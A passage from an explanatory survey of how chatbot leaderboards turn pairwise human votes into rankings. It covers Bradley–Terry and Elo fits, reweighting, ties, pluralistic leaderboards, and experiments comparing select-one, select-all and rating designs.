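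To find the strengths, evaluators maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the votes that people actually cast. If $w_t$ is the winner of vote $t$ and $l_t$ is the loser, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_t \log p_{w_t l_t}.$$

At the maximum, a small change in any strength makes no difference to $\ell$, which gives one condition for each model:

$$W_m = \sum_{k \neq m} n_{mk}\,p_{mk}.$$

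Here $W_m$ is the number of votes that model $m$ won and $n_{mk}$ is the number of votes between $m$ and $k$. The fitted strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. Two sets of votes with the same pairings and the same total wins for each model therefore give the same scores, even if different models won the individual comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) treats this as a reason to use the Bradley-Terry model in sport, because it extends the custom of ranking teams by wins to seasons in which teams face different opponents.

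In the following invented example, nobody has compared A with C.

| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | A wins 60, B wins 40 |
| B and C | 300 | B wins 240, C wins 60 |

B has the highest win rate at 70% (280 out of 400), while A has 60% and C has 20%. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A first, 0.41 ahead of B, which is 1.39 ahead of C. B's win rate is higher than A's only because three quarters of B's comparisons were against C, the weakest model. The fit also gives A an 86% chance of beating C, but this is an extrapolation and would be wrong if C were good at exactly the things A does badly.

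Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If every model on a leaderboard improved by the same amount, the gaps between their scores would not change. The fit also fails when a model has won all its comparisons, because its strength then grows without limit. It fails too when the models fall into two groups with no comparisons between them. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* proposes reporting the share of matches a competitor would be expected to win if it met every rival equally often. In the invented example, that share is 73% for A, 60% for B and 17% for C, which is easier to read than a strength.

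### Uneven pairings and the reweighted fit

Chatbot Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues designed its sampling rule to favour the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. Uneven sampling would affect only the precision of the scores if the Bradley–Terry model described people's votes perfectly, but otherwise it can also affect the order of the models.

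Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If all three pairs get equal numbers of votes, the models get identical scores. If almost all the votes are on A against B, the fit has to match that pair, so A comes first, C second and B last. If almost all are on B against C, B comes first. The rankings differ only because of how often each pair was shown, since people's preferences are the same in each case.

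Chiang and colleagues deal with this by dividing each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability $P$ of showing that pair:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \frac{1}{P(w_t, l_t)}\,\log p_{w_t l_t}.$$

If the site shows one pair of models a tenth as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. The resulting scores estimate those the site would have obtained by showing all pairs equally often. This weighting adds noise, because a few votes on a rare pair can carry a lot of weight, and it cannot make up for a pair with no votes. LMArena, the company behind the site, later released the software *Arena-Rank*, which still has a reweighting feature to treat models with fewer votes fairly. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also weights Arena votes by inverse probability.

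These weights correct for how often each pair appears, but people who vote more often still count for more, as in the pooled rate. To count every voter equally, evaluators would need a second set of weights.

### When win rates give the same order

If every pair has the same number of votes, $n$, ranking models by Bradley–Terry score and by win rate gives the same order. To see why, divide the condition for $W_m$ by $n$ and add $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides, as though each model had also played itself:

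$$\frac{W_m}{n} + \frac{1}{2} = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\theta_k)}}.$$

The sum now runs over the same list of strengths for every model and rises with $\theta_m$, so a model with more wins must have a higher strength.

Only a schedule that compares every pair of models equally often guarantees the same order. Equal totals for each model are not enough, because two models might each have 100 votes, with one facing strong rivals and the other weak ones. Writers on tournaments use "balanced" for both situations, but *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) calls a schedule balanced if every competitor has the same number of comparisons, and round-robin if every pair does.

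The argument also applies to the reweighted fit. If every pair has some votes and the weights make all pairs count equally, the fit ranks models by their average win rate, with each opponent counted once. Chatbot Arena's weights depend on the planned sampling probabilities, so its ranking matches this only approximately. Still, if all pairs have votes, a simple average of win rates would give much the same order. The fit is more useful for ranking models that have not been compared directly, predicting how often one model will beat another, and estimating margins of error.

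In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) compared three rules for ranking systems on a benchmark for interactive data dashboards. They ranked seven language models and a baseline of dashboards designed by people on 120 tasks. A model judged each pair, and its votes matched the human majority on 79.8% of 99 test pairs. The researchers left out comparisons in which the judge did not choose a winner. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone–Mosteller and average win rates all produced the same order.

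The agreement offers only limited reassurance. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair once on every task would give 3,360 comparisons, and the ranking used 3,325. With such an even schedule, Bradley–Terry scores and win rates were almost bound to agree. Thurstone–Mosteller is a slightly more independent check, but its curve has nearly the same shape as Bradley–Terry's. Other choices affected the ranking more. When Wang and Deng gave each topic equal weight, two systems with overlapping margins of error swapped places. When they used another model as the judge on a smaller sample, two of the 28 pairs changed order.

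### Elo ratings and the order of votes

Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the same logistic curve in different units. As Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, set it out, a model with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against a model with rating $R_B$ of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of $\theta$ corresponds to about 174 points, and Chatbot Arena still publishes its Bradley–Terry scores on this scale. A small lead makes a model only slightly more likely to win any single comparison. In an example ranking that LMArena published with its software, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 26 points ahead of the model in second place, which gives it a 54% chance of beating it.

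The main difference from Bradley–Terry is in how evaluators calculate the ratings. Elo changes them after every vote:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Suppose A and B both start at 1400 and $K$ is 32. If A wins the first vote and B wins the second, A ends at 1398.5 and B at 1401.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same margin. One win each ought to mean a draw, as it does under Bradley–Terry, but Elo favours whichever model won more recently.

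Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models and shuffled them into different orders. When one model won at least 60% of the votes, the ratings were stable. When the models were nearly equal, their ratings kept crossing and their final order was unreliable, especially with a large $K$. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles made the ratings stable, but it doesn't remove sampling error. A model with a true 51% chance of winning will still win fewer than half of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time, and neither Elo nor Bradley–Terry can correct for that.

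LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained its switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry in the blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes, but most language models stay the same after release. The group also had every vote in one place, so it didn't need to update ratings game by game. It had already been averaging Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes, and the switch left the ranking almost unchanged but made the margins of error more accurate. *am-ELO* (2025) also proposes a maximum-likelihood fit, because it gives the same answer for any order of votes.

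Bradley–Terry requires each model's strength to stay fixed, but companies can update a model without changing its name. LMSYS used to combine the votes for two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When it separated them, the older version scored 49 points higher, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 57% against the newer one. The gap does not prove the newer version was worse, because the two had faced different opponents and perhaps different users.

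Chatbot Arena's ranks also take margins of error into account. Chiang and colleagues ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose whole range of plausible scores lies above its own. Models too close to separate can therefore share a rank.

### Ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no room for ties. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss for both models, which is simple but treats a tie like a pair of opposite votes. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that it is more natural to model ties directly, and uses an extension that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970. In Davidson's model, the three possible results have probabilities in the proportions

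$$\text{A wins} : \text{B wins} : \text{tie} \;=\; e^{\theta_A} : e^{\theta_B} : \nu\,e^{(\theta_A+\theta_B)/2}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are. When $\nu = 0$, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. For a given $\nu$, ties are most likely between equally strong models, where their probability is $\nu/(2+\nu)$.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that Davidson's model is equivalent to a two-step process. The first step determines whether the annotator declares a tie. If there is no tie, the second step chooses a winner by the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The older Rao–Kupper model, which produces a tie whenever the difference between two responses falls below a threshold, can't be divided into steps this way. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019)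 notes that Davidson's model also preserves an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available.

The treatment of ties strongly affects the gaps between scores. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 declare a tie. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, which is a lead of 70 Elo points. Davidson's model takes the odds from the 40 people who chose a winner, so A leads by 3 to 1, or 191 points. Both figures are correct, but the 191-point lead reflects only how often A wins when people see a difference, while the 70-point lead also includes the ties.

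The order of the chatbots depends less on how ties are handled. The fitted strengths in Davidson's model have to reproduce each chatbot's wins plus half its ties, so the model and the half-win rule can rank chatbots differently only when some pairs have more votes than others.

Neither method distinguishes a tie between two excellent responses from a tie between two useless ones. Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button records this distinction, but a difference in strength between two models cannot represent it.

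### One ranking, two populations

Giving each model a single strength is a strong simplification. With 50 models there are 1,225 pairs, each with its own win probability, and Bradley–Terry describes them all with 49 differences in strength. Fang and colleagues point out that this forces the models into a consistent order. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. The fitted scores cannot represent cycles like those in rock–paper–scissors, even if the votes contain them.

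A more serious limitation is that even complete pairwise results do not show which preferences are held by the same person. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, called a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second consists of ten equal groups, each with its own ranking, chosen so that in every pair, the model earlier in the alphabet again wins by 60 to 40.

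Every pairwise result is therefore the same in both populations. Model a wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other five. Model b wins 40% against a and 60% against each of the other four, so its average win rate is $(40 + 4 \times 60)/5 = 56\%$. The average falls by another four points for each model after that. There are no ties, because everyone ranks the models in a strict order.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
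|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, both populations | 60% | 56% | 52% | 48% | 44% | 40% |
| Favourite of, first population | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Favourite of, second population | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f in both populations. In the first, 40% of people rank f first and everyone else ranks it last. In the second, all ten groups rank f fourth. Its average position is fourth in both, so the Borda rule cannot distinguish the populations either. Top-1 rates can, but calculating them requires knowing each person's favourite, which separate votes from anonymous users do not reveal.

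The fitted strengths also misrepresent the size of the preferences. Because a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats c by 60 to 40 and so on, a Bradley–Terry fit to neighbouring pairs alone would put a's chance of beating f at 88%. A fit to all pairs equally puts it at about 66%, and puts a's chance of beating b at only 53%. The true figure is 60% in both comparisons. Both fits preserve the order, but the gap in fitted strength between first and last place is about three times as large when only neighbouring pairs are used.

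Kemeny ranking, another way to combine people's orders, chooses the order with the fewest total disagreements with the individual rankings, counting one disagreement each time a person puts a pair of models the other way round. A model that beats every rival by majority always comes first. Finding the best order can take an impractical amount of computing when there are many models, so Colombo and colleagues used Borda's method as an approximation. Kemeny ranking doesn't distinguish the two populations either, because the number of disagreements depends only on how many people prefer each model to each of the others.

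One remedy is to fit separate scores for different groups. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models, which treat the votes as coming from several hidden groups, each with its own scores, but warn that these models are notoriously hard to analyse. HUMAINE, a survey of recruited participants, uses a hierarchical version of Bradley–Terry to estimate scores for known groups. Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but try to make its top places serve more people.

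### Local stability

Suppose a user tries the first three models on a leaderboard and keeps the best one. In the second population, a, b and c include everyone's favourite. In the first, 40% of people would try their three least favourite models. Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to rule out this kind of list. A set $S$ of $k$ models is locally stable if no model outside it is one that more than $1/k$ of people prefer to everything in the set:

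$$\max_{x \notin S}\; \Pr[\text{a person prefers } x \text{ to every model in } S] \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}.$$

A ranking is locally stable if its top-k set meets this condition for every $k$. To measure failures, the researchers multiply the largest such share by $k$, and any result above 1 is a failure.

In the first population, 40% of people prefer f to each of a, b and c. The limit for three models is 33.3%, so the top three fail with a ratio of 1.2. The top four and top five also fail, with ratios of 1.6 and 2.0. In the second population, every top-k set passes. But the standard is lenient for short lists. The top two pass in the first population because 40% is below the limit of 50%, even though a and b are the two worst models for everyone in that 40%.

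The order a, f, b, c, d, e would be locally stable in the first population, but it puts f second, even though f has the lowest average win rate and 60% of people consider it the worst model. This order suits someone who will try several models and keep one. If model a were unavailable and a company had to choose one replacement for all its users, b would be a better choice than f. A leaderboard has both kinds of reader, so even if the stable order is fairer, it isn't the more useful one for all of them.

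### The simulation based on Arena data

Haghtalab and colleagues designed two methods for producing stable rankings. Both find models that suit many people, set those people aside, and look for models that suit the rest. The first method does this for lists of increasing length and joins the results. The second adds one model at a time. The researchers proved a guarantee for the first method, but even with its best setting the guaranteed ratio is about 64. The ratio for a set of $k$ models can never exceed $k$, so the guarantee adds no information for a leaderboard of 20 models. The case for the methods therefore depends on their performance in simulations.

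For the main test, the researchers took the 20 highest-ranked models in a public set of Arena votes and simulated a group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each group's central ranking was the Bradley–Terry ranking for its category, and its size reflected the category's share of votes. Individual users' rankings varied randomly around the central ranking. Each pair of models that a user ranked in the opposite order to the central ranking multiplied the probability of that user's ranking by a dispersion parameter, $\phi$. Rankings within a group agree closely at $\phi = 0.1$ and vary widely at $\phi = 0.9$.

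| Dispersion $\phi$ | Bradley–Terry top-k sets that failed | Failures of the two proposed methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $k = 4$ and $k = 5$ | None |
| 0.5 | $k = 5$ | None |
| 0.9 | None | None |

The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry ranking to votes from 100,000 simulated users who each compared every pair, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain its failures. There were no failures at the highest dispersion, because the users no longer formed large groups with similar tastes.

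At $\phi = 0.1$, one model is enough to explain the failures. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in two categories that together made up about 30% of the simulated users, but only sixth in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking. At this dispersion, about 90% of a group's users have the group's top model as their own favourite, so roughly 27% of all users would prefer the preview to every model in the top four or five. This is above the respective limits of 25% and 20%, so the ranking failed the formal test. But the model ranked first overall was the later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so many of the users counted as neglected would have found a close relative of their favourite at the top. Local stability does not measure how much worse the listed models are for these users.

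The simulated users are also a rough substitute for real ones. A prompt category is not a group of people, since one person may ask for both code and poems. That person may need a different model for each task, and separate leaderboards by task would help more than a compromise ranking. The researchers also assume that someone who prefers A to B does so in every comparison. Real responses vary from prompt to prompt, and people sometimes change their minds, as they did in the small repeat test described earlier.

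In both methods, each question also depends on earlier answers, so evaluators can't apply them directly to votes they have already collected. In one run at $\phi = 0.5$, the first method required 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each and a maximum of 95. The second required 74,150 users, but they made a median of only 5 comparisons each and a maximum of 45. Even 5 comparisons is more than the average Arena user had contributed by January 2024.

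## Experiments comparing select-one, select-all and rating designs

A study's design can also affect the ranking, because it determines which marks annotators can make. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) tested several designs on four chatbots built from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The chatbots are obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers changed only how people judged them.

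### Seven ways to judge four chatbots

Three of the chatbots each had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but were trained on different conversation datasets: Blended-large on Blended Skill Talk, Topical on Topical Chat, and Wikipedia on Wizard of Wikipedia. The fourth, Blended-small, was trained on the same dataset as Blended-large but had 345 million parameters.

Workers chatted with the system and judged its responses at every turn. In the select-one design, they had to pick the best response even if all of them were poor, and the conversation continued from that response. In the select-all design, they ticked every response they found appropriate, if any. If they ticked several, the conversation continued from one of those, chosen at random. If they ticked none, the conversation continued from a random response in one version, and in the other the worker was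 asked to write a better reply.

The researchers ran these three designs with two chatbots answering each turn, and again with all four. In a seventh design, workers saw one response at a time and marked it as appropriate or not. The score was the same throughout:

$$\text{score of model } m = \frac{\text{turns on which workers picked } m}{\text{all turns}}.$$

Liu and colleagues call this score a win rate. That name suits select-one, which has no ties, but when workers can select both responses or neither, the score is a selection rate.

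The experiment involved 640 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers discarded every opening turn and all conversations in which a worker always clicked the same position or typed almost nothing. This removed 26% of the conversations and 32% of the turns, leaving 1,037 conversations with 10,043 turns.

### When workers can pick both or neither

Blended-large was the baseline in the two-chatbot designs. The table shows its score, followed by its rival's.

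| Rival | Select one | Select all, random reply if none ticked | Select all, worker writes reply if none ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical | 62–38 | 58–48 | 58–46 |
| Wikipedia | 62–38 | 57–51 | 54–48 |
| Blended-small | 61–39 | 57–45 | 57–45 |

Blended-large came first in every comparison, but the size of its lead depended on the design. It led Wikipedia by 24 points under select-one and by 6 points under both versions of select-all. Only the 24-point lead was statistically significant.

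Liu and colleagues suggest that select-one can exaggerate differences because workers must choose even when two responses are equally good or bad, but their figures show that this can't be the whole explanation. Under select-all, in the version with random replies, workers ticked only Blended-large on 43% of turns, only Wikipedia on 37%, both on 14% and neither on 6%. To reach 62% under select-one, Blended-large would have to win nearly all of the 20% of turns that were ties. In the version with written replies, workers ticked only Blended-large on 48% of turns and tied the two on 10%, so Blended-large would reach only 58% even if it won every tie.

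Chance may account for some of the difference, since the select-one result rests on 198 turns from 21 conversations. If every turn were independent, the change from a 24-point lead to a 6-point one would be a little over twice its standard error. But select-one also gave a wider lead over the other two rivals, so chance is a less convincing explanation. The designs also measure different things, because a worker can prefer one response while finding both appropriate. Carelessness may also contribute, because careless ticks bring two chatbots' scores closer together. Liu and colleagues noticed that some workers ticked a response to avoid writing one themselves.

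Ties are still informative. Workers ticked both responses on 14% of turns when comparing Blended-large with Wikipedia, but on 11% or fewer when comparing Blended-large with Blended-small. A forced choice would have hidden this difference. When workers ticked neither response, they wrote replies that developers can learn from. The researchers checked 33 of these replies and judged 55% of them better than the chatbots' responses.

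### How many turns each design needs

The researchers set their sample sizes before running most of the experiments, so that they couldn't keep collecting votes until a difference became significant. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using tests with a 5% risk of a false positive.

The statistical test depended on the design and the number of chatbots. With two chatbots, the select-one experiments used a binomial test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The select-all experiments used McNemar's test, which compares the number of turns on which workers ticked only A with the number on which they ticked only B, and ignores ties. With four chatbots, the select-one experiments used Pearson's chi-squared test to check whether all four received equal numbers of picks, and the select-all experiments used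 Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two options.

| Design | Turns required |
|---|---|
| Two chatbots, select one | 196 |
| Two chatbots, select all | 667 |
| Four chatbots, select one | 430 |
| Four chatbots, select all | 445 |
| One chatbot, appropriate or not | 126 |

From the first two figures, Liu and colleagues conclude that select-one needs only 30% of the sample that select-all does. But the figures assume differences of different sizes. A standard approximation reproduces both:

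$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,q}{d^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two scores and $q$ is the share of turns on which workers pick exactly one response. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. Under select-one, $q$ is 1, and 196 turns are enough to detect a gap of 0.20, which is a 60–40 split. Select-all needs 667 turns to detect a gap of 0.10 with ties on 15% of turns. Select-one would need more turns, 784, to detect the same gap. It may still be quicker in practice because it produced wider gaps, but the planned sample sizes don't show this.

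Showing all four chatbots together saves a lot of work. Testing the six pairs separately under select-all would take about 4,000 turns, while the researchers collected roughly 900 for each four-chatbot version. The saving is smaller than the difference in turns, because workers read four responses per turn and the gaps between chatbots shrink. Blended-large led Topical by 10 to 12 points when workers saw only those two, but by 7 or 8 when they saw all four.

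### Four responses at once, or only one

All three designs with four chatbots produced the same order. Judging each chatbot alone produced a different one.

| Model | Select one of four | Select all of four, random reply | Select all of four, written reply | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended-large | 28% | 37% | 32% | 87% |
| Wikipedia | 27% | 33% | 29% | 83% |
| Blended-small | 25% | 30% | 27% | 94% |
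| Topical | 19% | 29% | 25% | 84% |

The agreement between the first three columns is encouraging, but most gaps between the models are small. In the select-all data, only two of the six pairs differed significantly in both versions: Blended-large against Topical and Blended-large against Blended-small. Adjusting for testing six pairs at once would have left only Blended-large's lead over Topical significant in both. The order of the other three models is less certain, though if they were equally good, all three designs would have put them in the same order only 1 time in 36.

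When select-one is used with four chatbots, evaluators can compare any two by setting aside the turns on which workers picked one of the others. For Blended-large and Topical, that leaves about 122 picks to 83, which is a clear difference if the turns are independent. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that select-one can't show which pairs differ in this case.

In practice, select-all also resembled select-one. Workers could tick up to four responses, but they ticked an average of only 1.3 in one version and 1.1 in the other. Their standard for "appropriate" changed with the number of alternatives. They accepted Blended-large's response on 87% of turns when it appeared alone, 54% to 58% when it appeared with one other response, and 32% to 37% when it appeared with three. A selection rate from a select-all study therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot gives acceptable answers,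 and evaluators shouldn't compare rates from studies that showed different numbers of responses.

Blended-small had the clearest reversal in the experiment, ranking third of four when shown beside its rivals and first when judged alone. Liu and colleagues blame workers who approved of everything. In the other designs they could discard anyone who always clicked the same position, but a worker who approves every response shown alone may be sincere. Blended-small was also judged in only 13 conversations, so if one worker approved every response instead of half of them, its score would rise by about four points. The plausible range for its score, 91% to 98%, overlaps with Blended-large's range of 81% to 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of quality when workers approve nearly everything, so the result doesn't show that Blended-small was the best chatbot.

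### Turns that are not independent

The researchers pooled the picks from all turns, and their tests treated each turn as separate evidence. Within any one comparison, each worker could hold only one conversation per design, so workers' weights differed only with the length of their conversations. Averaging by worker would probably have changed little. Workers completed between one and 18 conversations each. The busy workers matter more when comparing designs, because agreement between two designs is weaker evidence if some of the same people took part in both.

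The greater problem is that turns in the same conversation come from the same person talking about the same subject. If marks within a conversation have a correlation of $\rho$ and there are $m$ turns per conversation, the sampling variance grows by a factor of roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 9.5 turns and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 1.85, and 199 turns contain about as much information as 108 independent ones. The overall difference between the four chatbots would then be barely significant in the select-all version with random replies and not significant in the version with written replies. The true correlation could be lower or higher.

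Liu and colleagues checked whether workers' choices depended on their earlier ones by calculating how often workers picked the same chatbot twice in a row. They found no consistent widening of the gaps between chatbots. This check would reveal an early lead that grows during the conversation, but it could miss cases where half the workers keep picking A and the other half keep picking B, because both chatbots would benefit equally. They also found that ties tended to cluster in the conversations of a few workers.

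Workers also favoured the responses they saw first. With two responses on the screen, they picked the first on 55% of turns and the second on 49%. With four, they picked each of the first two on 34% to 35% of turns and each of the last two on 28%. Liu and colleagues warn that this could account for about six points of difference between two chatbots, but that would happen only if one chatbot always appeared first, and their system shuffled the order. A chatbot that appeared first on 55% of turns by chance would gain only about 0.6 points over the other. Position effects are therefore a serious threat to a ranking only when the order is fixed. A language model judge can also assess every pair in both orders, as in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), whereas people would remember the first answer they gave.

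### Combining choices at each turn with a verdict on the conversation

A chatbot can win most turns and still be tiresome to talk to, so evaluators may want to score both individual turns and whole conversations. Besides the forced choice at every turn described earlier, Smith and colleagues had workers compare two complete conversations. In another design, workers chatted with one model, marked each response, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end. The table shows the win rates of BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, when workers judged which model they would prefer to talk to.

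| Rival | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Marks for each response, one model | Final rating, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, allowed to give short answers | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model (90 million parameters) | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The choices at each turn use winner-takes-all. For the last two columns, the researchers repeatedly drew a random score for each of two models and counted how often BlenderBot 3B's was higher. They don't explain how they treated equal scores. The columns don't measure exactly the same thing, so a higher percentage isn't always better evidence.

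The differences between columns still make sense. People notice that one answer is longer when they see both together, but may not miss the extra detail when they see only the shorter one. A model without dialogue training often gives replies that don't fit the conversation, which is more obvious to the person who just wrote the previous message than to someone reading the conversation later.

Averaging and winner-takes-all are two cases of one formula. If a model wins $x$ turns of a conversation and its rival wins $y$, its score for that conversation is

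$$\frac{x^p}{x^p+y^p}.$$

With $p=1$, this is the share of turns the model won. Smith and colleagues also tried $p=2$ and winner-takes-all scoring, which is the limit as $p$ grows. A model that wins three turns and loses two scores 60% with $p=1$, 69% with $p=2$ and 100% with winner-takes-all. Against the model that could give short answers, BlenderBot 3B's win rate under the same three rules was 67%, 72% and 74%.

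The larger margins under winner-takes-all don't mean stronger evidence, because the win rate also varied more. When the researchers split their data into blocks of 45 minutes' work, winner-takes-all raised the standard deviation of the win rate between blocks from 10 to 18 points in this comparison, and from 8 to 24 points in the comparison with the smaller model. Because winner-takes-all did worse, they went back to counting individual turns when they estimated how much work a significant result would need.

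The researchers then combined methods in two ways. They mixed choices at each turn with choices between complete conversations, in a ratio of one to five. The conversations in this mixture were between two copies of the same chatbot. For the model without dialogue training, the mixture gave BlenderBot 3B a win rate of 69%, which is simply the weighted average of the two parts:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 82\% + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 66\% \approx 69\%.$$

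A mixture like this always gives a result between those of the methods it combines. With one, evaluators can't end up with the worst method for a given pair of models, but here they lost most of the advantage of the choices at each turn.

For models that workers had judged one at a time, the researchers averaged the marks and the final rating of each conversation. Let $T$ be 1 if the worker approved of at least half of the responses in turns 3 to 6 and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be the final rating. With a weight of one to five, the combined score is

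$$\frac{1}{6}\,T+\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{R-1}{4}.$$

Combining the marks and the final rating in a ratio of one to five or one to ten detected differences fastest. These weightings did slightly better than the final rating alone and far better than the marks alone. The marks have more influence than the weights suggest, because $T$ is either 0 or 1, whereas most rescaled ratings lie closer together. After accounting for the spread of the ratings, a ratio of one to five is effectively closer to one to three.

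Smith and colleagues chose these weights by their results on the same three pairs of models, all of which they expected BlenderBot 3B to win, so the weights are not a general recommendation. They also left out the marks for the first two turns because doing so helped BlenderBot 3B. With all turns included, workers approved of 70% of its responses and 71% of those from the version allowed to give short answers. Without the first two turns, the figures were 71% and 70%. The order reverses, although the differences are far too small to matter statistically. If evaluators choose a rule because the expected winner does well under it, they cannot use the result to confirm their expectation.

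### From free-for-all picks to TrueSkill scores

Both experiments scored picks by counting them, whereas *FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) turned them into ratings like those of competitive players. Twenty students each chatted with five chatbots at once and picked the best response at every turn. All five chatbots then continued from that response. Each pick earned the chosen chatbot one point, and the points determined the chatbots' ranks for the conversation. The researchers fed these ranks into TrueSkill, a rating system for games with any number of players.

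TrueSkill describes each player's skill with a bell curve. The curve has a mean $\mu$, which is the current best estimate, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures the uncertainty. Every chatbot starts with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 25/3$. After each conversation, the system uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to update the estimates. A surprising result changes them more than an expected one, and $\sigma$ usually shrinks as results accumulate. The published score is

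$$S = \mu - 3\sigma.$$

A new chatbot therefore starts at zero. The score is a cautious estimate, because the true skill is very likely to be higher, but it penalises chatbots with few conversations. A chatbot with $\mu = 32$ and $\sigma = 2$ has a higher estimated skill than one with $\mu = 30$ and $\sigma = 1$, but ranks below it because it scores 26 rather than 27.

Ranking the chatbots within each conversation also discards the margin of each win, as does winner-takes-all. Suppose A beats B by three picks to two in each of two conversations and loses a third by five to none. B has nine picks to A's six, but A ranks above B in two of the three conversations.

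Ma and colleagues compared their TrueSkill scores with average ratings from a separate group of annotators. TrueSkill ranked the five English chatbots and the five Chinese ones in the same order as the ratings did, with correlations of 0.977 and 0.986. A method modelled on Chatbot Arena, using Elo ratings, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.835. Five chatbots form only ten pairs, and the Arena method ordered two pairs wrongly in English and one in Chinese. The chatbots also ranged from under 100 million parameters to 11 billion, so some of the differences were probably easy to see.

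TrueSkill may not explain this result. The Arena method differed from FFAEval in several ways. Among other things, it gave each chatbot its own conversation and asked for a verdict only after several turns. The researchers also applied TrueSkill to rankings of single responses, without a continuing conversation, and that method got two pairs wrong in each language. What annotators judged seems to have mattered more than the formula used to score their judgements. When the researchers limited conversations to one or two turns, FFAEval no longer reached its usual ranking, because some chatbots started well and then got worse.

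Sharing one conversation among the chatbots also seems to help. If each chatbot keeps its own history, the user's next message may refer to something only the preferred chatbot said, which is missing from the others' histories. When Ma and colleagues removed the shared history from the Chinese test, the correlation with the ratings fell from 0.986 to 0.878. They also found that the chatbot picked first was more likely to be picked later, though a better chatbot would tend to be picked in both early and late turns anyway.

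Like Liu and colleagues, they let annotators pick several responses. The order of the English chatbots stayed the same, and the correlation with the ratings fell slightly, from 0.977 to 0.946. They attribute the drop to annotators who gave credit to many chatbots at once. In both experiments, select-one and select-all gave the same order for the four or five chatbots tested, but neither experiment included models as closely matched as those at the top of a modern leaderboard.

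### Rating scales and rankings

Ratings are more informative than picks only if annotators use the scale consistently. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, gave the same 50 conversations to four groups of 40 workers. Each group judged the readability and coherence of responses from three chatbots in a different way:

- One group used a Likert scale from 1 to 6.
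- Another gave any number from 0 to 999, with a human reply fixed at 100 for comparison.
- A further group did the same, but software calculated the value of the human reply.
- The last group ranked the responses from best to worst.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation comes from differences between the responses. They calculated a consistency version, which ignores differences in annotator strictness, and an agreement version, which counts those differences against reliability.

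| Design | Readability: consistency | Readability: agreement | Coherence: consistency | Coherence: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Open scale, human reply at 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Open scale, calculated value | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

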